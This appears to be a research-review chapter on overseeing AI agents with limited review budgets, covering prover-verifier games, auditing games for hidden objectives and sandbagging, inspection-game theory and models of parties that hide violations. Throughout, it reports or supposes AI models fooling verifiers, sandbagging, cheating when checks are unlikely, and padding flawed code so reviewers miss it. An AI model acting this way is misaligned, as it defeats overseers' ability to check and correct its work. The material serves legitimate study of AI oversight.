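Developers can also reward a model for work that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to reach correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that human checkers made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

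The alternative uses two models. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Training alternates between them over several rounds:

1. The researchers collect correct and incorrect solutions from the prover and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
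2. They tell the prover to act as either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" author. They reward the helpful author for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky author for incorrect solutions that it scores highly.
3. They add the new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to its training examples. Both models then start again from their original state, and the next round begins.

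The most effective reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V′ is zero or negative, the prover receives −1. If V′ is positive, the prover gains V′ when the answer fits its role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and loses V′ when it does not. The prover therefore earns the most for solutions that are convincing and also correct or incorrect as its role requires.

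The game aims to produce a verifier that is complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those a prover wrote to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game reaches equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes that provers can use any strategy, and it does not guarantee that training real neural networks will reach that equilibrium. The researchers therefore tested soundness by training new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. These attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers trained for more rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computation, no attack after the first round succeeded within the 8,000 training steps allowed.

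To test whether the benefit carried over to people, the team gave solutions to 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgments. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Over the training rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and reached correct judgments faster. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct far more often. The training lowered L compared with training for correctness alone, but it required extra computation before deployment.

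OpenAI reports that the method also achieved only half of the accuracy improvement that came from training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports about 60% accuracy with the method, against 80% with training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, and suggest that it may be larger than necessary because the model has to work out the answer in the same text that the reader uses to check it.

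The 2026 work on decoupled games uses one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the finished solutions without changing the answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the rewritten versions 56.9%, so accuracy barely fell. A single model trained with roughly OpenAI's method got 22.3%. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of using separate models, since the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score.

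A translator that keeps all of the solver's answers also keeps the wrong ones, which made up 43% of the answers here. The rewritten solutions tended to be shorter and more structured, but they help a reviewer only if they make mistakes easier to see, which has not been tested. Translation may also suit proofs better than software. A reader can accept a clear proof without caring how the model first found the answer, but when code is convoluted, explaining it clearly does not change the code in the product.

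Both experiments relied on mathematics problems with known answers, which the training needs to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Training also became unstable when Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. When they used one as large as the prover, it did not grow harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read. They could not rule out poor settings as the cause. If the pattern holds, a developer would have to find a verifier with weaknesses like those of the intended human readers, and keep finding new ones as the prover improves.

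### Searching a whole model for a planted flaw

Reviewers sometimes need to check the model itself rather than one piece of its work. Researchers practise this in auditing games, in which one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it with limited time and access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in RLHF would rate highly, including where those ratings were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

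Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's parameters and training data, and they searched the data, tested the model's behavior, and used tools to interpret its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, did not find the objective. One team is too few to establish that the missing access caused the failure, but the result fits the idea that L depends on what a reviewer may inspect as well as on how hard the flaw is to see. An auditor who can search the training data may answer a question in hours that would take far longer to answer through conversation alone.

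Taylor, Black and colleagues, working with the UK AI Security Institute, ran a later game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which performed below their real ability under certain conditions. Even with more access, a second team could not reliably tell which ones did. Tests that relied only on the models' answers failed. Further training brought out the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

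The games could be easier or harder than everyday review. Auditors know that someone may have planted a flaw, so they search more carefully than a reviewer who expects routine work. They are also specialists who spend far longer on one model than most organisations could spend on one item. But a planted flaw may be unlike an accidental one. Wen and colleagues, for example, found that a detector for deliberate sabotage failed on errors from ordinary training.

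### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines a fixed amount of reviewer time with an agent that benefits from using up that time. The patent examiners had less time, but the applications did not change in response. Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for approval, and any extra difficulty for the checker was a side effect. The sneaky prover in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because it was rewarded for getting wrong solutions past a checker. But the checker was a small model, and the reward did not depend on how long checking took.

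The human evidence on the sneaky prover is also weak. In a pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit, checkers became less accurate on the prover's solutions in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the result. Kirchner and colleagues describe their pilot as potentially flawed.

In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of one model, rewarding the first for correct work alone and the second for correct work that also takes a reviewer longer to check. They could estimate that time with a model of reviewer effort. They would then select items with the same mix of correct and flawed work from each copy, so that a difference in quality isn't mistaken for a difference in how hard the work is to check. Finally, they would randomly assign reviewers to deadlines of, say, 5, 10 and 20 minutes, without telling them which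 copy had produced each item.

Varying the deadline would make it possible to measure L as the time reviewers need to find a chosen share of the flaws, such as 90%. If reviewers given ten minutes did as well on the second copy's work as reviewers given five minutes did on the first's, the training would have roughly doubled L, and doubling the budget would make up for the increase. If reviewers given 20 minutes still missed the flaws, more time would be a poor remedy, and the organisation would need different tools or access.

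A second stage could give each reviewer an hour for a batch of 12 items and let them divide it as they like. Some might spend most of the hour on the slowest items and approve the rest with little scrutiny. Others might reject anything they could not check quickly. Those rejections would lose the organisation some good work, but they would also remove the agent's reason to make its work slow to check.

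## How does a limited inspector deter cheating?

A reviewer who checks only part of an agent's work can still deter cheating, as long as cheating leaves the agent worse off on average. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector with limited resources faces an inspectee who can gain by breaking the rules. Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced them in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted ways to monitor arms control agreements.

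In these models, deterrence can hold through several increases in the cost of checking and then fail at the next one. An inspector can get more deterrence from the same budget by committing to a checking policy in advance. Both results assume that the inspected party responds to expected penalties, and there is little evidence so far that AI models do.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose an agent gains G from cheating if the reviewer misses it. If the reviewer catches it, the agent gains nothing and incurs a penalty F. Honest work brings neither the gain nor the penalty. If the reviewer catches a cheat with probability p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pF on average. This is zero or less when p is at least G/(G + F), the deterrence threshold.

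When reviewers choose items at random, p equals coverage multiplied by the detection rate, the share of cheats that a full check finds. If the penalty is four times the gain (F = 4G), the threshold is 0.2. The table assumes a fixed budget and a detection rate of 90%, and shows what happens as the effort needed to check each item doubles three times.

| Coverage | Chance of catching a cheat | Average value of cheating |
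|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | −3.5G |
| 50% | 0.45 | −1.25G |
| 25% | 0.225 | −0.125G |
| 12.5% | 0.1125 | +0.4375G |

The software team whose coverage fell to 25% would still barely deter cheating. If the effort needed to check the agent's work doubled once more, cheating would become worthwhile for the agent. The agent's behavior might not change at all during the first two doublings, so the team could easily conclude that its oversight was still adequate.

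A larger penalty can compensate for lower coverage. At 12.5% coverage, F would have to rise from 4G to about 7.9G. The gain from cheating varies from task to task, so deterrence fails gradually across a workload as coverage falls, starting with the most profitable cheats. With the penalty fixed at 4 units, 25% coverage deters any cheat worth up to 1.16 units, and 12.5% coverage deters only those worth up to 0.51.

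Meeting the threshold exactly does not stop all cheating. In an example from Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, the inspectee gains 2 from a violation if nobody inspects and loses 1 if the inspector catches it, so the threshold is 2/3. The inspector gains 1 for catching a violation, loses 2 for missing one, and loses 1 for an unnecessary inspection.

No fixed pair of choices is stable in this game. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee complies and inspecting becomes a waste, but once the inspector stops, the inspectee violates again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning each side chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. The inspector inspects two-thirds of the time, and the inspectee violates a quarter of the time.

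### Inspections spread over time

Dresher's game adds a fixed budget of inspections, which the inspector can use over a larger number of periods. The inspectee can violate at most once and sees each inspection as it happens. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. The inspector's payoff is +1 for a catch, −1 for a missed violation and 0 if there is no violation, and the inspectee's payoff is the negative of that.

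Let v(n, m) be the inspector's expected payoff with n periods and m inspections left. If no inspections remain, the inspectee violates safely, so v(n, 0) = −1. If there is an inspection for every period, the inspectee complies, so v(n, n) = 0. Otherwise each period has four possible outcomes:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n − 1, m − 1) | +1 |
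| Inspector does not inspect | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The inspector chooses the probability of inspecting, p, that gives the same expected payoff in both columns. The inspectee then cannot do better by picking one column over the other. The values follow in order from the shortest game:

1. **Two periods, one inspection.** Compliance gives the inspector −1 after an inspection and 0 otherwise, or −p on average. Violation gives p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The two are equal when p = 1/3, so v(2, 1) = −1/3.
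2. **Three periods, two inspections.** Compliance gives −1/3 after an inspection and 0 otherwise, or −p/3 on average. Setting this equal to 2p − 1 gives p = 3/7, so v(3, 2) = −1/7.
3. **Three periods, one inspection.** Compliance gives −1 after an inspection and −1/3 otherwise, or −1/3 − 2p/3 on average. Setting this equal to 2p − 1 gives p = 1/4, so v(3, 1) = −1/2.

If the inspector has the budget for two inspections and each comes to use twice as much of it, only one inspection is possible. The inspector's expected payoff then falls from −1/7 to −1/2. When both players make their equilibrium choices, the chance that the inspectee gets away with a violation rises from 24% to 62.5%, and the chance that it complies throughout falls from 65% to 25%.

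*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves a more general version in which an inspectee caught in a violation loses b instead of 1. For three periods and one inspection, the value is −2/(b + 3). The inspector would therefore have to raise the penalty from 1 to 11 to get back to −1/7 with only one inspection.

Von Stengel also proves that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its gain, the best inspection probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections remain, so the inspector does not need to know whether the inspectee violated in an uninspected period. This matters for reviewers because they usually do not know what was in the work they left unread.

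The inspector struggles to deter cheating largely because the inspectee can count inspections. Once the last one is over, nothing deters a violation. Suppose instead that the inspector secretly picks two of the three periods at random. Each period then has a 2/3 chance of inspection. If an undetected violation gains the inspectee 1 and a detected one loses it 1, any chance above 1/2 deters violations, so the inspectee complies throughout. With only one secret inspection, the chance falls to 1/3 and deterrence fails. An organisation can therefore get more from its review budget by hiding from an agent which of its earlier items a person read, although the agent may be able to infer this from the comments it receives.

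### The value of commitment

In Dresher's original game, the inspector wins by catching a violation. In most real inspections, catching a violation is still a loss for the inspector, though a smaller one than missing it, because the inspector would rather the inspectee had complied. This gives the inspector a credibility problem, because the inspectee knows that the inspector would prefer not to use an inspection if the inspectee is going to comply.

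Commitment solves this problem. The inspector announces the probability of inspection for each period and uses a random device, such as a roulette wheel, to make each decision. In 1966 Michael Maschler studied this arrangement for a single violation, and von Stengel extends it to several. The inspector uses the same probabilities as before, but the inspectee now complies as long as any inspections remain. At those probabilities the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating, and the inspector could make complying the better choice by inspecting slightly more often.

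How much this helps depends on the payoffs. Suppose a missed violation costs the inspector 1, a caught one costs the inspector half as much, and the inspectee's gain and penalty are both 1. Von Stengel's formulas give these payoffs to the inspector over three periods:

| | Two inspections | One inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | −0.57 | −0.80 |
| With commitment | −0.14 | −0.50 |

An inspector who can commit but has only one inspection does slightly better here than one who has two inspections but can't commit. The budget still matters, because the committed inspector's loss equals the chance of running out of inspections before the final period. When each inspection uses twice as much of the budget, that chance rises from 1/7 to 1/2.

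The result requires an inspector who prefers compliance. In Kolokoltsov and Yang's example, the inspector gains 1 for catching a violation and loses 1 for inspecting a compliant party. At an inspection rate of 2/3, the inspector averages −2/3 if the inspectee complies and 0 if it violates. This inspector would do best to announce a rate just below the threshold and let violations happen. An organisation that pays its reviewers for each flaw they find could create the same incentive.

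A commitment to random checks is hard to keep when the review queue is growing. A manager who has promised to check a random quarter of all changes will be tempted to skip some when a deadline approaches, especially if recent checks found nothing. Drawing the sample automatically and recording each check would make skipped checks easier to notice.

### An auditor with its own incentives

Another option is to reward a separate auditor for doing the checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this with two AI systems, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides which ones to send for a fuller check. An answer counts as aligned if it is what the overseer wanted and misaligned if, for example, it is persuasive but wrong.

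The auditor earns a reward for catching a misaligned answer, pays a cost for every audit, and pays a further cost for a false alarm when the audited answer was aligned. If the solver's answers are aligned with probability a, an audit is worth on average

(1 − a) × catch reward − a × false-alarm cost − audit cost.

The auditor is indifferent about auditing when this equals zero. Solving for a gives the alignment probability in equilibrium:

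a = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost).

Suppose an auditor gains 10 for catching a misaligned answer and loses 2 for a false alarm. If each audit also subtracts 1, 4 or 7 from the auditor's payoff, the probability of alignment is 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25 respectively. The more effort an answer takes to check, the more misaligned answers the auditor has to expect before checking is worthwhile.

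The solver's payoffs determine how often the auditor checks. Suppose a misaligned answer brings the solver an extra gain of 1, and an audit that exposes it reduces the solver's reward by 5. The solver is indifferent between giving an aligned and a misaligned answer when the auditor checks 20% of answers, however much effort an audit takes. This is the deterrence threshold again, since the 5 corresponds to G + F, the difference between getting away with a cheat and being caught.

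When each audit takes more resources, the auditor checks less often at first. The solver then gives more misaligned answers, which makes each audit more likely to earn the reward for catching one, so the auditor returns to its earlier rate. The solver continues to give more misaligned answers than it did before.

In this model, a larger penalty for the solver reduces auditing but not cheating. If the penalty for exposure is 10 instead of 5, auditing 10% of answers is enough to make the solver indifferent between cheating and not cheating, so the auditor checks half as often. The alignment probability stays the same because the solver's penalty does not appear in the auditor's calculation. The political scientist George Tsebelis described this effect, known as the paradox of penalties, around 1990. Laboratory experiments with people, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, support only part of it.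 Higher punishments did reduce inspection, but they also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts.

The paradox also depends on the overseer being free to cut back on audits. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove that when the overseer commits to an audit policy, higher penalties never make the best available outcome worse, because the overseer can reduce audits in proportion to the increase in the penalty, saving money while keeping the same deterrent.

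A fixed review budget makes rising audit costs more damaging than the formula implies, because the formula puts no limit on how many audits the auditor can buy. Auditing 20 out of 100 answers costs 20 when each audit costs 1, and 80 when each costs 4. With a budget of 40, the auditor can check only 10 of the 100 answers at the higher cost. That is below the solver's threshold, so the solver does best by giving a misaligned answer every time instead of half the time.

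AI systems also may not reach the equilibrium through training. Agarwal and colleagues note that it is not generally stable, so two systems that adjust to each other step by step may circle it or move away. They therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep both systems behaving well.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

One experiment tested this idea with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either abstained or wrote one test that a correct program should pass and the solver's program should fail. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards over 80 rounds of training, favouring sets that had recently led to good outcomes.

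With these adaptive rewards, the share of the solver's outputs that were incorrect programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on held-out tasks. The researchers also trained a pair with one default set of rewards throughout, a pair with simple right-or-wrong rewards, and a solver on its own. The pair with the default rewards did best of these three, ending at 59.8%, and the adaptive method's share was 52% lower than that. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent programming-contest problems, the adaptive method's share was 56.75%, which was 32% lower than the 84.0% for the pair with right-or-wrong rewards.

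Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer more often. When the researchers forced it to attempt the held-out tasks it had skipped, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% across all tasks, so it was skipping tasks it would probably have got wrong. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

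In the run with default rewards, auditing collapsed partway through training, with the auditor abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver becoming more competent, which left the auditor too little reason to keep checking. That cannot be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out tasks were still incorrect programs at the end. The default rewards gave the auditor 1 point for a catch and deducted 2 for an invalid test, so abstaining may have been safer than attempting a difficult test.

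The experiment supports the claim that poorly chosen rewards can stop an auditor from checking. It does not test the formula's prediction about verification cost, because it did not vary the cost of an audit. It also did not limit the number of audits.

For work without automatic tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that they have not yet tested. An auditor screens every answer from the solver, and a judge that takes more resources to use, such as a human reviewer, examines every answer the auditor flags. The judge also examines a random share of the unflagged answers, chosen after the answer and the auditor's decision are final and kept secret from both the solver and the auditor. The judge's findings can then count against the solver and against an auditor that did not flag the answer.

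Suppose the auditor flags 60% of misaligned answers and the judge examines a random 10% of the rest. The judge then sees 64% of all misaligned answers. If the auditor stops flagging, the judge still sees 10%, which is not enough to deter cheating at the earlier threshold of 0.2. A judge who recognises 90% of the misaligned answers it sees would have to examine a random share of at least 22% to deter cheating without the auditor's help.

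A related safeguard is to test the auditor with planted violations. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who showed in 2012 that occasional deliberate violations can keep a costly monitor honest. An auditor that may be facing a planted flaw has a reason to look even when real flaws are rare.

### Dividing a budget among many parties

An inspector with many inspectees must decide how to divide its checks among them. Das and colleagues study this problem for claims such as applications for government benefits. Each claimant has a true category but may claim one that pays more. The inspector announces in advance how many claims it will audit in each category, depending on the pattern of claims. In AI oversight, the claims might be agents' statements about how thoroughly they tested their work, with stronger statements earning faster approval.

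If a false claim is more rewarding in one category than in another, the overseer should move audits towards the first category until both are equally rewarding. Categories that attract no false claims need no audits. Auditing every category at the same rate would waste checks on claims that nobody has a reason to fake and leave too few for the most rewarding false claims.

In one of the paper's simulations, claims in three categories pay 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty for a false claim is the payment plus 1.5. Of every 1,000 claimants, about 649 belong in the lowest category, 333 in the middle and 18 in the top. To remove the gain from lying, the overseer has to audit about 29% of middle claims and 44% of top ones. If everyone is honest, this takes about 103 audits.

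A budget of 103 audits is still not safe. If all 1,000 claimants say they belong in the top category, each faces only about a 10% chance of an audit. A false top claim is then worth about 2.54 on average, while an honest middle claim is worth 2, so nobody has a reason to stop lying. Das and colleagues prove that the overseer can rule out this outcome only if the budget exceeds a threshold, about 222 audits in this example. With a budget above that, the overseer can sustain honest claims while carrying out only about 103 audits, because the audits held in reserve make mass lying unprofitable.

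Suppose an organisation's budget covers 300 audits, and then the cost of each audit doubles. The budget now covers 150, which is more than the organisation needs when everyone is honest but too few to rule out mass lying. Its records would show spare capacity even though it had lost the reserve that protected it.

Das and colleagues assume that claimants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the overseer. This may be too pessimistic for a thousand strangers, but it is more plausible for a thousand copies of one AI model, which would tend to make the same choice in the same situation without communicating. The results come from proofs and simulations in which every audit reveals whether the claim was false.

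Kolokoltsov and Yang's main model shows a different effect of a limited budget. One inspector watches a large population and spends more on inspection as the average violation becomes more serious, up to a fixed maximum. Once spending reaches that maximum, inspection no longer increases, even if violations get worse.

In *Audit Games* (2013), Jeremiah Blocki and colleagues consider a defender who can audit only one of several different targets. The defender chooses how likely each target is to be audited and how severe the punishment will be. Punishment also harms the defender, for example by creating a fearful workplace, so the harshest penalty is not necessarily the best.

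A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), gives the defender several auditors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. Total reviewer hours can then overstate the chance that a given target is checked. If only one reviewer understands the security code and can check one change a day, but two arrive each day, their average chance of review is at most 50%, however many other reviewers are free.

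*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) deals with queues of alerts, such as warnings about suspicious access to a database. The auditor works through the types of alert in a chosen order, with a maximum budget for each type. Attackers can observe this policy before deciding which kind of attack to attempt. If the early types use up the whole budget, the auditor inspects none of the later types, and an attacker can choose an attack that triggers one of those.

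Suppose an auditor has 12 hours, routine alerts take one hour each and serious alerts take two. If the auditor checks routine alerts first without a limit, 12 of them use up all the time. A six-hour limit on routine alerts leaves time for at least three serious ones. If routine alerts take twice as long to check, the auditor inspects three of them instead of six, but still has six hours for serious ones. The limit keeps longer checks in one category from reducing coverage of the others. Randomizing the order of categories also makes it harder for an attacker to find one that is unlikely to be checked.

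Reserving part of the budget for random checks would also help the protocol in which an auditor's review uses much less of the budget than a judge's. If the judge has to examine every flagged answer first, too many flags can leave no time for random review. The reserve would preserve the minimum chance of detection that deterrence depends on.

### Do penalties work on a trained model?

Applying these models to AI requires defining what a penalty is to an AI system. A person who knows the fine for an offence can weigh it against the likely gain. Agarwal and colleagues use a narrower sense of "incentive" that doesn't require such reasoning. In their sense, training gives a model an incentive for a behavior if the training signal makes that behavior more likely.

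On this reading, the threshold predicts whether training will discourage or encourage cheating. Suppose honest work earns a reward of zero, F = 4G and the detection rate is 90%. At 25% coverage, cheating earns −0.125G on average, so training discourages it. At 12.5% coverage, it earns +0.4375G, so training encourages it. Falling below the threshold during training is therefore worse than losing a deterrent, because training then teaches the model to cheat.

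Even above the threshold, penalties may not teach a model to be honest in general, because each cheat the reviewer misses still earns a reward. A model that can tell when a check is likely could learn to cheat only when one is unlikely. It could also learn to hide its cheating better, which would lower the detection rate that is held fixed in the calculation.

Experiments that only describe incentives to a model provide weak evidence of deterrence. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) used GPT-4.1, now an old model, to play a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposed trades and made specific claims about their purpose and risk, and the risk manager audited 30% of the proposals. The researchers varied what the trader gained from approval and what it lost if an audit found a false claim.

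| Gain from approval | Penalty | Detection needed to deter | Audits that found a problem | Approved trades that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

The third column uses the threshold formula without the small cost of writing an explanation. Since the risk manager audited 30% of proposals, it could detect at most 30% of false claims. The theory therefore predicts cheating in the first two rows and possible deterrence only in the third, but the trader behaved almost the same way in all three.

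Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of random audits kept the trader from breaking the rules, but their figures fit at least as well with a model that was disinclined to lie in the first place. In their main comparison, fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules even when the risk manager never audited. In another condition, each audit checked a single claim and never found a problem, so the trader was never penalized, yet only 0.6% of approved trades broke the rules.

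*Incentive-Responsive Agents* similarly reports that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62) in 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks. Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. The experiment did not measure cheating. The paper also reports that its incentive system reduced the rate of gaming from 33% to 12%, but that figure comes from a simulation in which the author specified how agents respond to incentives.

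Agarwal and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence that rewards and penalties can change a model's behavior than that larger penalties deter more. Among the eight sets of rewards, one deducted 1.8 points when the auditor caught an incorrect program and another deducted 0.4. By the end of training, the controller's estimates of how well each set worked were almost identical, at 0.263 for the harsher set and 0.278 for the milder one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two sets also differed in what they gave the solver for errors the auditor missed, and the controller kept switching between sets.

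Penalties can also make a system cautious instead of honest. In a side experiment, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it 0.1 points for abstaining, 1 for a correct program and nothing for an incorrect one. It learned to abstain on 97.5% of held-out tasks. Incorrect programs almost disappeared, but correct ones also fell to 1.5% of its outputs.

A direct test would train copies of one model on tasks where cheating is possible, with the same chance of detection for every copy but a penalty above the threshold for some and below it for others. Researchers would then measure how often each copy cheats when a check is likely and when it has reason to believe nobody will look. None of these experiments did this, so an organisation that uses the formula to set its checking rate has to guess both G and F.

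## What if the inspected party can make inspection harder?

When the inspected party can hide its violations, checking more often or raising the penalty works less well and can even lead to more violations, because both measures make hiding more valuable as well as honesty. In the main economic model of this problem, more thorough checks do not have that drawback, as long as hiding takes some money or effort. Field evidence from Indian factories and American tax audits is consistent with favoring better checks over more checks, but neither body of evidence includes a measure of how much the inspected parties were hiding.

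The deterrence threshold leaves hiding out, because it treats the detection rate as fixed. Early economic work on law enforcement made a similar assumption.

### High fines and rare checks

The economist Gary Becker set out the case for large penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. A risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, is deterred equally by a 10% chance of a $500 fine and a 5% chance of a $1,000 fine, since each costs $50 on average. The larger, less likely fine takes less police and court time. If all offenders were risk-neutral, society would lose least by making the chance of conviction very small and the fine large enough to compensate.

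This would suit an organisation with a fixed review budget, which could respond to costlier checks by raising penalties.

Becker added his own qualifications. Some offenders like risk and respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. The data he had on major US crimes suggested that many offenders did. Juries may also refuse to convict when the penalty is severe, and the public may object to ruining the few offenders who are caught while the rest go free.

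In Becker's model, offenders do nothing to change their chance of being caught and fined. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let them spend money to reduce that chance, and found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best. Becker could treat the social cost of a fine as about zero because it moves money from the offender to the public, but money spent on hiding benefits only the offender.

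Suppose hiding costs $20 and lowers the chance of a fine by three percentage points. Under the first policy, with a 10% chance of a $500 fine, hiding saves the offender an average of $15 in fines, which is less than it costs. Under the second, with a 5% chance of a $1,000 fine, it saves $30, so the offender hides. The chance of a fine falls to 2%, and the offender pays an average of $20 in fines plus $20 for hiding. The total of $40 is less than the original $50, so the switch to higher fines and rarer checks has weakened deterrence.

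The result depends on how hiding reduces the chance of being caught. If the same $20 cut that chance by 30% of its starting level, hiding would save $15 under either policy, and the switch would not encourage it. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006) extends Malik's analysis and identifies a case in which Becker's advice still holds. If offenders' hiding responds more to how often sanctions are imposed than to how heavy they are, the maximum fine is always efficient, because making sanctions rarer discourages hiding more than making them heavier encourages it.

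Langlais also found that harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests while offenders commit more crimes. An authority that judged its policy by the number of arrests could therefore think crime had fallen when offenders were hiding more, much as the software manager in the earlier example could think the work had improved when flaws had been missed.

### A firm that chooses between care and hiding

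In 1994 the economist Anthony Heyes, in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, modelled a firm that can respond to inspection by polluting less or by becoming harder to inspect. His examples of the second response include "sanitised areas", clean but useless installations that a plant builds to show inspectors. US inspectors often had to start outside the boundary fence with remote sensors, so a firm could make detection harder by buying more land around its plant. One chemical company fought the use of aerial photography as far as the Supreme Court. Firms that report on their own pollution can also produce so much data and paperwork that outsiders struggle to find the parts that matter.

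The sanitised areas work by diluting the inspector's sample. If one of a plant's 20 outlets is illegal, an inspector who tests five at random has a 25% chance of testing it. If the firm adds 20 clean dummy outlets, the chance falls to 12.5%. An AI agent could get the same effect by surrounding a flawed function with correct but unnecessary code.

In the model, a firm may accidentally release a prohibited substance, which counts as a violation. The firm and the regulator control these quantities:

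- **e** is the firm's spending on care. The probability of a violation, π(e), falls as e rises, but each extra dollar of care reduces it by less.
- **n** is the firm's investment in "uninspectability", or hiding, and **γ** is the price of one unit of it.
- **g** is the probability that the regulator inspects the firm in a given period.
- **t** is the thoroughness of an inspection.
- **p(t, n)** is the probability that inspecting a firm in violation leads to a penalty. It rises with t and falls with n.
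- **f** is the fine.

The firm chooses e and n to minimise its total expected cost:

e + γn + π(e) · g · p(t, n) · f

The last term is the expected fine. The firm pays a fine only if it commits a violation, the regulator inspects, and the inspection succeeds. At the firm's best choice, the last dollar spent on care and the last dollar spent on hiding each reduce the expected fine by one dollar.

If the firm cannot change n, the familiar results hold, and more frequent inspections, more thorough inspections and higher fines each lead it to take more care.

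If the firm can change n, more thorough inspections still always make it take more care, and the increase is larger than when n is fixed. Heyes assumes that a more thorough inspection makes each unit of hiding less effective, so the firm hides less. Violations then become easier to prove, which gives the firm another reason to prevent them.

Frequency and fines are less reliable. They appear in the firm's cost only as the product g · f, so they have the same kind of effect. When g · f rises, the firm has more to gain from care, but it also has more to gain from hiding. If it hides more, each violation is less likely to lead to a fine, and care becomes less worthwhile. Heyes proves that the second effect is the larger one, so that more inspections or higher fines reduce care, exactly when

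p_n² > p · p_nn

Here p_n is the rate at which p changes as the firm hides more, and p_nn is the rate at which p_n changes. The condition holds when each extra unit of hiding removes a larger share of the remaining chance of detection than the unit before it. This would be true of a cover-up that leaves investigators plenty of usable evidence until the last few traces are gone.

### An illustration

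Heyes does not work through a numerical case. The functions and numbers in this one are purely illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let

π(e) = (1 + e)^(−1/2) and p(t, n) = (1 − n/t)²

with γ = 1, t = 10 and g · f = 10. The condition for hiding gives 1 − n/t = γt√(1 + e) / (2gf). Substituting this into the condition for care gives √(1 + e) = γ²t² / (8gf). The probability of a violation is therefore

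π = 8gf / (γ²t²)

which equals 0.80 at the starting values.

One policy change raises the frequency of inspections by 10% and costs 10% more. Another makes each inspection 5% more thorough and inspections proportionally less frequent. If the cost of an inspection is proportional to its thoroughness, the second change doesn't change total spending.

| | Starting point | 10% more inspections | 5% more thorough, proportionally rarer |
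|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on care (e) | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Investment in hiding (n) | 3.75 | 4.83 | 2.12 |
| Chance that inspecting a violator succeeds (p) | 39% | 27% | 64% |
| Probability of a violation before hiding adjusts | 80% | 77.5% | 79.8% |
| Probability of a violation after hiding adjusts | 80% | 88% | 69% |

With more inspections, the regulator pays more and violations rise by 10%, but the number that lead to a penalty falls by 17%, the same paradox that Langlais described. With more thorough inspections, violations fall by 14% and the number that lead to a penalty rises by 34%. A regulator that looked only at penalties would draw the wrong conclusion from both changes.

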